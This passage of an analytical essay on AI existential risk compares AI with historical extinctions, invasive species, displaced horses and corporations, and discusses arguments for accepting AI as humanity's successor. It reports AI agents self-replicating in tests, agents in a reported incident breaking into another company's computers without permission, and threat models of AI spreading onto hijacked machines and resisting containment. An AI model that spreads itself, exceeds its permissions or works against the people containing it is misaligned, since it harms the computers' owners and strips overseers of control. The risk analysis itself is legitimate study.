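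That comparison shows that a well-chosen simple rule can beat agents that adapt to each other with poor information, but it is weaker evidence that intelligence itself does harm. Johnson calculated the results for the random agents, the simplest population, and set each agent's chance of trying so that it exactly matched the capacity. The random agents therefore started with the solution that the other agents were trying to learn. Johnson also reports that larger models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse than small ones in the same game, which supports his title more directly.

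He also found that some agents did very well while the system as a whole was failing. When there was room for only one agent, one type of agent won 84 per cent of the time in the population that formed groups. But the system avoided overload in only 8.5 per cent of rounds, so at least 75 of those 84 percentage points came from overloaded rounds, in which agents won by holding back, as they had learned to do.

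With 15 agents, forming groups reduced overload by about 12 percentage points when the resource could serve 40 per cent of them, but increased it by about 9 points when it could serve 67 per cent. Groups limited how many agents tried to use the resource at once, which helped when capacity was low and hurt when it was high. Johnson wrote the grouping rule into the surrounding software, so these groups are not evidence that AI agents form factions on their own.

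The experiments study competition between AI systems, whereas the gorilla and moa comparisons depend on competition between AI systems and people. An overload can still harm bystanders. In Johnson's example, monitors and pumps on a hospital ward share one wireless channel, and a patient could suffer if an alert arrived late.

Competition with people for electricity already exists in a limited sense. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, but more than a fifth of Ireland's. The remedy depends greatly on whether the demand comes from a company or a machine, though a household whose bills go up may not care. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin for several years, and the companies had to build elsewhere, whereas moa had no such way to refuse hunters.

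The biological mechanism would be present if AI systems acquired resources for their own uses and people couldn't stop them. A population of AI agents running on stolen computing power would be a small example, because the computers' owners would lose what the agents used. At present, people decide most of what AI consumes, to serve customers or to get ahead of rivals.

### What AI still needs from people

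Richards and colleagues based much of their case for coexistence on AI's need for human labour. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems lose their incentive to serve people once they can repair themselves well enough. AI's need for human labour has shrunk more for some kinds of work than for others.

People's share of the labour has shrunk most in research. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (November 2026), AI agents now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People do a much smaller share of this labour than they did a few years ago, but they still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide what the next generation of AI should be like.

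The physical work has changed less. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people, and its suppliers of machines, chemicals and very pure silicon employ many more. Power stations need fuel and maintenance, and crews in lorries still put power lines back up after a storm.

Running a data centre takes far fewer people than building one. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 processors, faults and other unplanned events interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Software dealt with nearly all of them, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. Software can work around a broken processor but can't replace it. A data centre without technicians might therefore run for some time, slowly losing capacity, if the electricity stayed on.

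This also limits self-spread. An AI system can copy itself onto a computer within hours, but it can't increase the number of computers, which depends on factories that people run. A population of copies might grow very fast until it had taken every machine it could reach, and then only as fast as people built more. The snake didn't have this constraint, since it could feed on birds and produce more snakes.

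Something can depend on people without depending on their goodwill. City rats eat human food and live in human buildings, though nobody keeps them on purpose. Similarly, a copy of an AI system running on a hijacked computer would use electricity the owner paid for and benefit from repairs the owner arranged. People could withdraw that support only if they knew where the copy was or were willing to switch off many machines they needed.

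As Richards and colleagues argued, AI's present dependence on people gives a capable system a reason not to kill everyone. But that dependence is poor evidence that AI will treat people well. Medieval lords depended entirely on peasants to grow their food, but this didn't make the peasants free.

The dependence could also end sooner for some tasks than for others, since robots might take over data-centre maintenance long before they could build a chip factory. The few skilled people AI still needed would be in a strong position, at least until machines replaced them too.

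### The evidence on each cause

| Cause | Evidence that AI shares it | Evidence against | Observation that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-spread | Leading models replicated in 81% of Palisade's tests, up from 6% a year earlier | Weak defences, chosen targets and instructions to replicate; no measurement of losses | Whether uninstructed agents try to spread, and whether they add copies faster than ordinary defenders remove them, in a sealed but realistic network |
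| Competition for resources | Data centres use power and land that people could use; Johnson's agents often overloaded a scarce resource | People decide most of what AI consumes; the experiments had no human competitors | Whether AI systems acquire resources for aims nobody gave them, and keep them when people try to take them back |
| Cooperation within a group | The agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated an attack without permission; larger groups do better on several tasks | Coordination can cost more than it gains; no data on adding new units | Success rates for groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents on the same replication task, in a controlled environment |
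| Independence from human labour | AI does a growing share of AI research | People set research priorities, make the chips, and maintain the power supply | How long data centres, power stations and chip factories can keep running, and replace worn-out parts, without human work |

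## Which past cases should count

Only some of the causes behind the past cases apply to AI, so people can disagree in good faith about which cases resemble it. The choice can greatly change the result. Among species that have had to live with humans, almost none died out in one reference class and all did in another.

### One question, many rates

The lowest figure for the share of species that have gone extinct since about 1500 comes from counting every known species. Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022), in *The Sixth Mass Extinction*, take 882 extinctions from the Red List, the main international register of threatened species, and compare them with roughly 2 million known species. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, used a later version of the list with 989 extinct species. Assessors had examined only 163,022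 species for that version, and dividing by that number instead of 2 million makes the share more than ten times as large.

Mammals have done worse, with at least 351 species lost in the last 126,000 years, 80 of them since 1500, compared with about 5,700 living today (*The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*). Large mammals did worse still as humans spread around the world. About half of the species over 44 kg died out, and two thirds of the genera (groups of closely related species), according to *Historical and current distribution ranges and loss of mega-herbivores and carnivores*. Only 11 of the 57 species of plant-eating mammal that weighed a tonne or more survived (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024, *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*).

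The closest relatives of modern humans did worst. By a common count, five other human species were alive at some time in the last 130,000 years, and all are now extinct: Neanderthals, Denisovans, *Homo erectus* and two small species from islands in Indonesia and the Philippines.

| Reference class | Period | Share that died out |
|---|---|---|
| All known species | Since 1500 | 0.04% |
| Species that assessors have examined | Since 1500 | 0.6% |
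| Mammal species | Since 1500 | 1.4% |
| Mammal species | Last 126,000 years | 6% |
| Large mammal species | About 50,000 to 10,000 years ago | About 50% |
| Large mammal genera | About 50,000 to 10,000 years ago | About 67% |
| Plant-eating mammals of a tonne or more | Late Ice Age to AD 1000 | 81% |
| Other human species | Last 130,000 years | 100% |

The share lost to extinction depends on whether we count genera or species. Suppose two genera have one species each and a third has two. If the two single-species genera die out, two thirds of the genera are lost but only half of the species.

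### Why the first rate is tiny and the last is total

Most known species are insects and other invertebrates, and hardly anyone has checked whether they still exist. Cowie and colleagues argue that the Red List therefore misses most extinctions. They extrapolate, "boldly" in their words, from snails and other molluscs to estimate that 7.5 to 13 per cent of known species have died out since 1500, at least 170 times the official figure. *This is the way the world ends*, a study of Australian invertebrates, notes that the known figures could be wrong in either direction. Assessors may have concentrated on groups already in trouble, which would make the extinct share too high, but they rarely assess unnamed species, many of which may have died out unnoticed.

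Counting from 1500 also leaves out the mammoth and the moa. Most of the large animals still alive in 1500 had already lived alongside people for thousands of years, so they were the species able to survive human contact.

The length of the period matters too. If large mammal species had died out at a steady rate over those 40,000 years, about 0.9 per cent of them would have disappeared every 500 years, less than the 1.4 per cent of all mammal species lost since 1500. But the losses weren't steady, and the delay between people's arrival and the extinctions varied too much to be turned into a rate per century for AI. The moa lasted about two centuries after people arrived, while *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* estimates that Australia's large animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people reached the continent.

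The 100 per cent in the last row rests on five cases. Even if each species had a 45 per cent chance of surviving, all five would still die out about one time in twenty. Neanderthals and Denisovans have descendants among people alive today, though they have to be counted as extinct species. The class is also very narrow. Widening it to include the other great apes would add gorillas, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, which are endangered but not extinct.

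### What would justify a choice

Barnett complains that people pick analogies for rhetorical effect, and the same is true of reference classes. The remedy is to apply Bartha's test, under which a past case belongs in the class if it has the features that produced the outcome.

Large mammals are the most defensible class in the table for displacement by a more capable newcomer. They bred slowly, as humans do, and the newcomers had uses for their bodies and their land. Evidence also suggests that a short shared history with humans made the losses worse. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* found uniformly high losses where modern humans were the first members of the human lineage to arrive, and minimal losses in sub-Saharan Africa. If a changing climate had killed many of these animals, the extinction rate would overstate the losses a capable newcomer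 causes. Svenning and colleagues find little support for climate as a major cause, though some researchers still disagree.

If AI improves gradually and in public, people will have time to adapt, as Africa's animals had time to adapt to humans. A sudden jump would put people closer to the position of Australia's *Diprotodon*. Even gradual improvement would allow only years or decades, compared with more than a million years in Africa, though people adapt much faster than animals evolve.

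More than eight billion people also live across every continent, and none of the lost animals was so numerous and widespread. Wiens and Saban found that 76 per cent of the genera lost since 1500 lived only on islands, although islands have only about a fifth of all species, and they warn against applying island losses to the mainland without careful justification. So the extinctions of large mammals are good evidence that a short shared history is dangerous, but the 50 per cent figure doesn't apply to people.

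### The tens rule

Invasion biology once seemed to offer a usable rate of harm. In the 1990s the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter set out the tens rule, which holds that about one in ten introduced species establishes itself in the wild and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. About 1 per cent of introduced species would therefore become pests, which sounds reassuring if AI is compared to an invasive species.

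Later counts didn't support it. In 2005 Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer studied the freshwater fish, birds and mammals that people had introduced between Europe and North America. About half established themselves, and about half of those spread. That is about one in four, though a species that spreads isn't always a pest. Their figure may be somewhat too high, because introductions that fail quickly, such as a few birds that die within a week of release, seldom get into the records.

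Even under the original rule, which gives each introduction a 1 per cent chance of producing a pest, 300 independent introductions would produce at least one pest about 95 per cent of the time. Developers release new AI models far more often than snakes were introduced to Guam. But the rule is about pests, and most pests never drive another species extinct.

### What nobody could have recorded

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, says in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that rapid destruction of the world by an AI seems unlikely at first sight, because no other entity has ever done it. But no observer can record the extinction of her own species, so everyone who looks back will find that their species has survived, however dangerous the past was.

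Suppose a hundred civilisations each face a danger with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, and another hundred each face one with a 1 per cent chance. About ten survive in the first group and 99 in the second. Historians in every remaining civilisation can truthfully write that their species has always survived.

Philosophers disagree about what such a historian should conclude. On one view, she is probably in the safer group, because survivors are ten times as common there, and her clean record is good evidence of this. On another, the record is not evidence either way, since she could not have observed anything else. Anyone unsure which view is right should give the record less weight than an outsider would after watching a single civilisation from a safe distance.

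The effect is strongest for events that leave no observers. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so its absence since 1945 is ordinary evidence about the risk, though limited. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of 81 years without such a war would be about 44 per cent. At 5 per cent a year it would be less than 2 per cent, so the record is evidence against a risk that high. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the absence of nuclear war has made governments behave as if deterrence will work forever, and that early success in controlling AI could make them complacent in the same way.

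Selection can also make the past look more dangerous than it was. The class of "other human species" excludes our own, which survived. If it is included, one species in six survived. If the Neanderthals had survived instead of us, they could have compiled the same table and found that all the other human species had died out.

People who doubt the danger often cite failed prophecies of doom. Grace mentions the "population bomb", the fear in the 1960s and 1970s that population growth would soon cause mass starvation. A list of past predictions of human extinction will contain only failures, because nobody would have survived to record a success. A fairer list would cover warnings of smaller disasters, some of which came true. Engineers and journalists had warned for years that a hurricane could flood New Orleans before one did in 2005.

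### Technologies, weapons, diseases and companies

Some writers prefer to exclude biological cases. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to technologies such as electricity and the internet, none of which has come close to wiping out humanity. They expect AI's effects to take decades because organisations are slow to change. Factories, for example, took about forty years after the first power stations opened to reorganise around electric motors.

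A reply called *AI is not normal technology* objects that a transformation can be gradual and still differ in kind from all earlier ones. The most important difference is that AI agents can choose how to achieve an aim, which earlier machines didn't do. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers. Earlier technologies are therefore better evidence about how quickly businesses will adopt AI than about what it might do once they have.

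The 2023 statement on extinction uses a different reference class, placing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Neither has ever caused human extinction, so the comparison gives no base rate for extinction. It does show that governments can treat a danger as urgent before the worst has happened.

Nuclear and biological dangers have physical ingredients that governments can guard. In *Against doom and pause AI*, the blogger segyges thinks AI is dangerous in roughly the way that physics and biology are, but points out that it has no equivalent of uranium or smallpox samples, so physical controls will work less well or at least very differently. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Advanced chips are a partial substitute because few factories can make them, but the same chips also run harmless services, and copying a trained model uses up no scarce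 material. AI also differs from a warhead or virus in that it might deliberately work against the people trying to contain it, as Carlsmith points out.

Grace herself compares AI to corporations, substituting companies for AI systems in the standard argument for AI risk. Companies pursue goals that differ from human welfare, nobody knows how to give a company exactly the right goals, and a large company can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, companies should by now have taken control of the future from humans, but most people regard them as a problem that societies can keep under some control. Grace considers the reply that companies consist of people, who can restrain them, or that companies aren't clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She answers that people making the argument about AI then have to include these points and show that AI would lack the same restraint.

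The reply about people is a good one. The East India Company had an army of about 200,000 men in the early nineteenth century and ruled much of India, so a corporation can take over a country. But it needed soldiers, many of whom mutinied in 1857, and the British government took control of its territories the next year. A company run and defended by AI would have no soldiers or clerks who could refuse orders. Grace's comparison therefore refutes the simplest form of the argument, but it doesn't refute a version that depends on AI not needing people.

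### "AI is different"

*But AI is Different*, a 2026 essay, objects to the way people dismiss precedents for AI. The first argument it discusses is that humans have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, so they could presumably control AI. The usual reply is that slaves had human aims and limited power. The second is that humans and chimpanzees don't pursue one goal to the extreme, to which people reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would find something to maximise. The third is that a shortage of computing power limits how fast AI can improve itself, and the reply is that a cleverer system would find a way round it.

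The essay calls this kind of answer self-sealing because it places superintelligence outside every sample of past cases, assumes that enough intelligence can overcome any obstacle, and describes the future system so vaguely that it can differ in whatever way the argument needs. According to the essay, this is why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk at 1 per cent or at 50 per cent.

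A gap of that size can also arise without any self-sealing. Suppose the only two classes are past technologies, none of which caused extinction, and large mammals, half of which died out. Someone who gives large mammals 2 per cent of the weight gets a risk of 1 per cent, and someone who gives them all the weight gets 50 per cent. They could agree on every fact about the past and still disagree about what AI resembles.

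The precedents are also less reassuring than the essay assumes. The sultans of Egypt relied on the Mamluks, whom they had bought as slaves and trained as soldiers. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan and went on to rule the country for more than 250 years.

The charge is fair against some writers. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) say that anyone who uses the past to argue that AI is safe "stands on shaky ground". But they answer sceptics who call some future advance impossible by saying that many things AI does today would have seemed impossible a generation ago. That answer is also an inference from the past, so if history is too weak to support reassurance about AI, it is too weak to support their answer.

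The essay has a similar problem. It claims that philosophical arguments about unprecedented events have a poor forecasting record, and its example is Russian revolutionaries who debated the future for years and missed what would matter most for their economy. One failure chosen after the event doesn't establish a poor record. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard worked out that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, years before anyone had found an element that would sustain one. He could reason from established physics, and forecasters of superintelligence mostly have nothing comparable, but a fair count would still have to include successes like his.

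In a comment under the essay, a self-described AI agent argues that putting AI into a reference class is as uncertain as taking it out of one, and that deep uncertainty about something so serious is a reason for caution. The first point is right. The second supports some caution but no particular amount, and it applies equally to any disaster that nobody can rule out.

### A rule for both sides

Anyone who rejects a past case should say how AI differs from it and explain how that difference would change the outcome. They should then reject every other case to which the same explanation applies, whether that case is alarming or reassuring.

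| Reason for rejecting a case | Reassuring cases it removes | Alarming cases it removes |
|---|---|---|
| The source of the danger could not act without people, as AI might | Past technologies, corporations | Nuclear weapons |
| Nobody designed the stronger party, as people design AI | Bees, jellyfish | Gorillas, large mammals, Neanderthals, Guam's birds |
| The two sides had far longer to adapt to each other than people will have with AI | Africa's surviving large mammals, bees | Gorillas |
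| Nothing in the case was as capable as a superintelligence | All of them | All of them |

Someone who rejects the corporation analogy because corporations can't act without people can still accept the gorilla analogy, since humans never needed gorillas to act. But if they reject the corporation analogy because nothing like superintelligence has existed before, they must also reject the gorilla analogy. Someone who rejects the gorilla analogy because people design AI must also reject the bee and jellyfish analogies, but can accept the corporation analogy, since people design corporations too.

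## Harm to individuals and the survival of whole systems

People who agree on which past cases resemble AI can still disagree about whether those cases ended badly. Chickens, for example, number more than 20 billion, far more than any other bird, so by the usual measure of evolutionary success they have done very well from living with humans. But most chickens raised for meat spend about six weeks in a crowded shed before slaughter.

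Ecologists and evolutionary biologists mostly study populations, so by "success", "fitness" or "recovery" they usually mean that numbers or species have held up, whatever the animals' lives are like. A forest can recover from a fire that killed every deer in it. These words work well in ecology, but they can mislead when applied to AI, as in a prediction that humanity will "persist". Lo and Zhao, for example, judge human survival by whether the population shrinks, which leaves open how people live.

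### Four outcomes

The table separates what happens to people from what happens to the species and to the larger system of institutions, industry and machines.

| Outcome | People alive at the time | Human species | Larger system | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many die and civilisation recovers | Billions may die | Survives | Shrinks, then regrows | No |
| People live on without control | May live comfortably | Survives | Keeps running under AI | Yes, if the loss is permanent and rules out most of what humanity could have become |
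| Humans vanish and an AI economy continues | All die, violently or of old age | Extinct | Grows | Yes, unless the AI systems carry on what matters about humanity |
| The whole system fails | All die | Extinct | Gone, though microbes survive | Yes |

If a pandemic killed 80 per cent of the world's population, about 1.6 billion people would be left, roughly as many as in 1900. It would be by far the worst event in history, but not an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. If people stopped having children, humanity would die out without anyone being killed, and that would normally count as an existential catastrophe. Whether a catastrophe is existential depends on how much of humanity's future is lost, not on how much people suffer. A danger from AI that someone says "isn't existential" could therefore still kill billions of people.

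The second outcome is the hardest to classify. The milder form of gradual disempowerment ends there, with people in a position like that of cattle, or of mitochondria, whose numbers grew as they lost their independence. If people lived comfortably under AI rule, someone who cares only about how pleasant their lives are might see no catastrophe, but someone who thinks people should govern themselves would. More facts about the case would not settle the disagreement.

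### The horses that farms no longer needed

The economist Wassily Leontief compared the future of human workers to the fate of American horses. For a long time, new technology seemed to do horses no harm. As *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one was left three years after the railway opened. But trains brought more goods to stations, and horses had to haul them onward, so the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

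Engines that could do nearly all of a horse's jobs, by contrast, replaced most horses. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, gives almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, a fall of about 87 per cent.

The system that the horses had served did very well. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that draught animals on farms had eaten the produce of about 22 per cent of US cropland, and those in cities and mines another 5 per cent. The land feeding horses and mules peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915. Tractors freed that land to grow food for people, and anyone who judged American farming by its output would have seen only progress.

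It is less clear how much the horses suffered. In 1940, slaughterhouses under federal inspection killed 18,700 horses and mules for animal food, equal to 6 per cent of that year's fall in numbers. In 1956 they killed 185,000, equal to about 49 per cent of that year's fall. Much of the decline, especially early on, therefore happened because farmers didn't breed replacements for animals that died. A horse that no longer had to pull a plough may have had a better life. The shrinking population doesn't measure the harm to each horse, just as the huge number of chickens doesn't measure how well each one lives.

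Some economists argue that people can't lose all their work to machines, because they will always be relatively better at something. The essay on horses gives a counterexample. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or do 5 ton-miles of haulage, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or do 50 ton-miles. The horse is relatively better at ploughing, and if it ploughs one acre, the tractor has time for 10 more ton-miles. But if haulage earns 5 cents per ton-mile, the extra haulage brings in only 50 cents, and a farmer whose horse costs 60 cents a day to keep will sell it. Like the orchid hunter who competes with a cheap robot, the horse can still do useful work, but the work doesn't pay enough to live on.

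In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Brynjolfsson and McAfee set out the main disanalogies between people and horses. Horses had no property and no vote, and couldn't revolt. People also sometimes want the company of another person, as when they go to a play or see a therapist. One can add that farmers decided how many foals were born, whereas people have children for their own reasons and would not stop just because employers had no use for them.

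These differences are large, but property protects only people who own it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5 per cent of the total wealth. They propose spreading ownership, as Alaska does by paying residents a share of its oil money ($1,884 each in 2014). Voters could bring this about while their votes still count, but on the gradual disempowerment account, votes would probably lose their force once a state no longer needed its citizens' work. The differences between people and horses are therefore most useful if people act on them early.

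The Amish, a Christian group that mostly farms without tractors, still use horses for work. A reader of the essay joked that, from a horse's point of view, the Amish are an aligned superintelligence. The Amish could do without horses but choose to keep them, so the fate of horses elsewhere depended on their owners' values as well as on the engine.

### The good of the whole

Environmental philosophers have argued for decades about whether to judge an outcome by its effect on a whole system or on the system's individual members. The American ecologist Aldo Leopold (1949) wanted people to see themselves as ordinary members of the community of soils, waters, plants and animals rather than its conquerors. His best-known principle is that an action is right if it tends to preserve that community's "integrity, stability, and beauty". Comstock, in *Two Views of Animals in Environmental Ethics*,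 contrasts holism, the view that value lies in ecosystems, with animal individualism, which places value in human and non-human animals.

Holism and individualism conflict in practice. Brennan and Lo (2002), in *Environmental Ethics*, ask whether culling feral animals is permissible, or even required, when an ecosystem's integrity depends on it. In the Galápagos, conservationists shot well over 100,000 goats because they were stripping the islands of the plants that giant tortoises eat. A holist can easily approve of this, but an individualist who approves has to explain why the tortoises' interests outweigh those of so many goats.

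In 1980 the philosopher J. Baird Callicott defended an extreme form of holism, writing that an individual deer is less precious the more deer there are. He suggested that there should perhaps be about twice as many humans as bears, allowing for differences in size. There are probably between one and two million bears, so this would leave a few million people. Tom Regan, who held that individual animals have rights, replied in 1983 that such an ethic was "environmental fascism", because it would let the community sacrifice any of its members for the greater good.

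*Ethical Theories and the Environment* reports that Callicott later came to hold that communities and their individual members both have value in themselves. Leopold had already asked for respect for fellow members as well as for the community. In *Why the Standard Interpretation of Aldo Leopold's Land Ethic is Mistaken*, Budolfson argues that people misread Leopold by concentrating on the famous principle.

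Regan's objection is decisive against the extreme view, which would permit mass killing whenever a population was too large. It is weaker against Callicott's later view, but that view gives no rule for cases where the good of the community conflicts with the good of its members, and those are the cases that matter for AI. A writer who says that "the system" would adapt to AI, without saying what would happen to the people in it, has in effect taken the extreme view.

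### Why extinction might be worse than the deaths

Individualists can also undercount a loss if they consider only the people alive at the time. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so the deaths of the last 1 per cent could prevent nearly all of human history.

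Bostrom has put a number on this. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time, for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives:

10^9 × 10^9 / 100 = 10^16

If extinction would mean the loss of 10^16 lives, cutting its risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10^−8) would save 100 million lives on average. On this reasoning, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs almost anything else a government could do.

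The calculation treats a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death. Many philosophers reject this because nobody suffers the loss. Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Someone who agrees with him can still think extinction worse than the deaths alone, because people alive now care about their grandchildren and want their work to outlast them. But these reasons depend on the concerns of people alive now, so they aren't multiplied by 10^16.

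### How people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They asked members of the British public to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of people, and one that killed everyone. Most ranked the first best and the last worst. These participants then said which was greater, the difference between the first and second outcomes or the difference between the second and third. Other groups saw a changed version of the question, and the team repeated the study in the United States. The table gives the share who found the second difference greater, and so thought extinction uniquely bad.

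| Version of the question | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and humanity has a very long and happy future if it survives | 77% | 67% |

Parfit guessed right about most people. The researchers think this is because people feel strongly for the victims and so concentrate on the immediate deaths, 80 per cent of which happen in both catastrophes. People feel less strongly for zebras. (In the US, the difference between the answers about sterility and those about killing people might be due to chance.) By contrast, 24 of 28 people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting.

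People were about twice as likely to treat the loss of the species as the main loss when asked about zebras rather than humans. A reader of an AI analogy about the moa may therefore think about the loss of the species, then think about individual deaths when the analogy turns to humans. The effect is limited, though, since most people didn't find the extinction of zebras uniquely bad either.

The version with the happy future made the largest difference, but it combined two changes, a description of a wonderful future and a statement that all human knowledge and culture would be lost if everyone died. The reminder about long-term consequences had already raised the British figure from 23 to 50 per cent, so much of the effect came from getting people to think about the future at all.

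Not everyone thinks human extinction would be bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which between 66 and 70 per cent of American and Chinese participants said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. Between 6 and 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Americans ranked preventing it sixth of eight public priorities, just below law and order and just above better transport.

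The typical American in one of these surveys put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and said it would have to be 30 per cent for preventing extinction to be society's top priority. In an experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some people about a danger to a city of one million, to bring out how much larger the stakes of extinction are. This cut the required chance from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but had no detectable effect on how those people ranked extinction against health care or education. Most people evidently don't set priorities as Bostrom does, by multiplying stakes by probabilities, though this doesn't show which method is better.

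### Accepting AI as a successor

A few AI researchers think that AI could replace humans without great loss. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, built in our image and able to carry on our culture without the limits of slow, fragile bodies. He thought we should give them every advantage, as parents do, and step aside once we had nothing left to contribute, perhaps after a comfortable retirement supported by the machines.

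Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, argues that AI will inevitably succeed humans. He reasons that there is no world government to stop it, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. In his account, the universe has produced stars, then living things that copy themselves without understanding how they work, and now designed beings. He thinks people can choose to be proud of these beings as their offspring, and he doesn't see why anyone would want to keep greater beings subjugated.

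Moravec's idea of AI as humanity's descendants is more plausible now than it was in 1988, because AI systems learn from a large body of human writing. They inherit our languages and much of our knowledge, but they may not inherit our concerns. The comparison also gives little support to the idea that AI should displace humans, because parents are usually content for their children to outlive them but not to force them out of their home.

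Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes an outcome that should worry anyone attracted to succession, a technologically brilliant society in which nobody is conscious and so nobody benefits. He calls it a "Disneyland without children". It would have factories, trade and scientific discoveries, but on most accounts of value it would be worthless, because nobody in it could enjoy or suffer anything. Measures of output would not reveal the problem, just as American harvest figures didn't reveal what had happened to the horses.

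This reply works only if the AI systems have no experiences, and nobody knows how to tell. If they do have experiences, and their lives go well, Parfit's argument could even support succession. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 counts only human lives, but his larger estimates include minds that run on computers. Anyone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad because of the future it destroys has to say whether a future full of happy machines would make up for it. If they think it wouldn't, their objection must rest on something else, such as a special attachment to humanity or the wishes of the eight billion people the machines would replace.

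Those wishes are the more serious difficulty for Moravec and Sutton. A successor's good life doesn't justify taking the lives of people who never agreed to make way for it. The objection is much weaker if people choose over many generations to have fewer children or to merge with machines. If succession were inevitable, people would have reason to prepare for it, but not to welcome it.

### Judging intelligence by how long it lasts

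In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (August 2026), Klotz uses how long other organisms have lasted to question whether general intelligence is worth building. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that first filled the air with oxygen, have existed for around three billion years. Horseshoe crabs have lasted about 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, which has developed several means of destroying itself within 300,000 years. In earlier mass extinctions, small bodies and flexible diets helped animals survive, and intelligence doesn't appear among the factors that mattered.

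Klotz distinguishes what helps an individual from what helps its species. Birds with relatively large brains are less likely to die in a given year, but mammals with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction because they breed slowly. He concludes that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it. Even a perfectly aligned AI system might therefore be dangerous, because its abilities could change the world faster than anyone could predict the consequences.

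Klotz's main comparison is uneven because it sets horseshoe crabs, a whole lineage of mostly extinct species, against humans, a single species. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so humans, at 300,000 years, are not unusually short-lived, and the primate lineage goes back more than 50 million years. Klotz admits that we notice long-lived lineages because they survived, while many equally simple ones have vanished. The mass extinctions are also weak evidence about whether general intelligence helps a species survive, since no species that had it was alive at the time.

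Species without human intelligence can also destroy themselves. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. By 1963 there were about 6,000, which had eaten most of the lichen they needed in winter, and three years later only 42 were left. The herd then died out. Reindeer elsewhere were unaffected, but humanity, like the St Matthew herd, has only one place to live. Intelligence gives a species more and faster ways to destroy itself but also, as Klotz grants, a chance of seeing the danger coming. It also makes possible defences that other species lack. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small, harmless asteroid and measurably changed its orbit.

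The paper is most convincing when it warns against assuming that intelligence must be good for its owners, and less so when it offers persistence as a neutral measure. We can measure how long both crabs and people last, but whether lasting longer is better depends on what lasts. Some sulphur bacteria have hardly changed in 2.3 billion years, yet few people would trade a shorter human future for a longer one that contained only these bacteria. Klotz partly accepts this, agreeing that understanding and beauty may have value that doesn't depend on survival.

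### From what happens to what is good

In 1740 the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from saying what is to saying what ought to be, without explaining the step. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that whatever natural feature someone identifies with goodness, one can still sensibly ask whether things with that feature are good. One of his targets was Herbert Spencer, who had suggested that more evolved behaviour was better.

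The same step appears in arguments about AI. Someone might argue that it would be acceptable for AI to displace us because more capable species have always displaced weaker ones. This argument only works if whatever has always happened is acceptable. For most of history, nearly half of all children died before adulthood, but nobody thinks this makes vaccines and clean water a mistake. Sutton's history of the universe has the same gap, because coming after living beings doesn't make designed ones an improvement.

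Reassuring comparisons also need a premise about what we value. If most species live alongside stronger ones, that is some evidence that humans might live alongside AI, but it doesn't show whether they would live well. Facts about nature can still matter to a moral argument once someone has stated what they value. For example, anyone who wants humanity to last has good reason to care how slow-breeding mammals die out.

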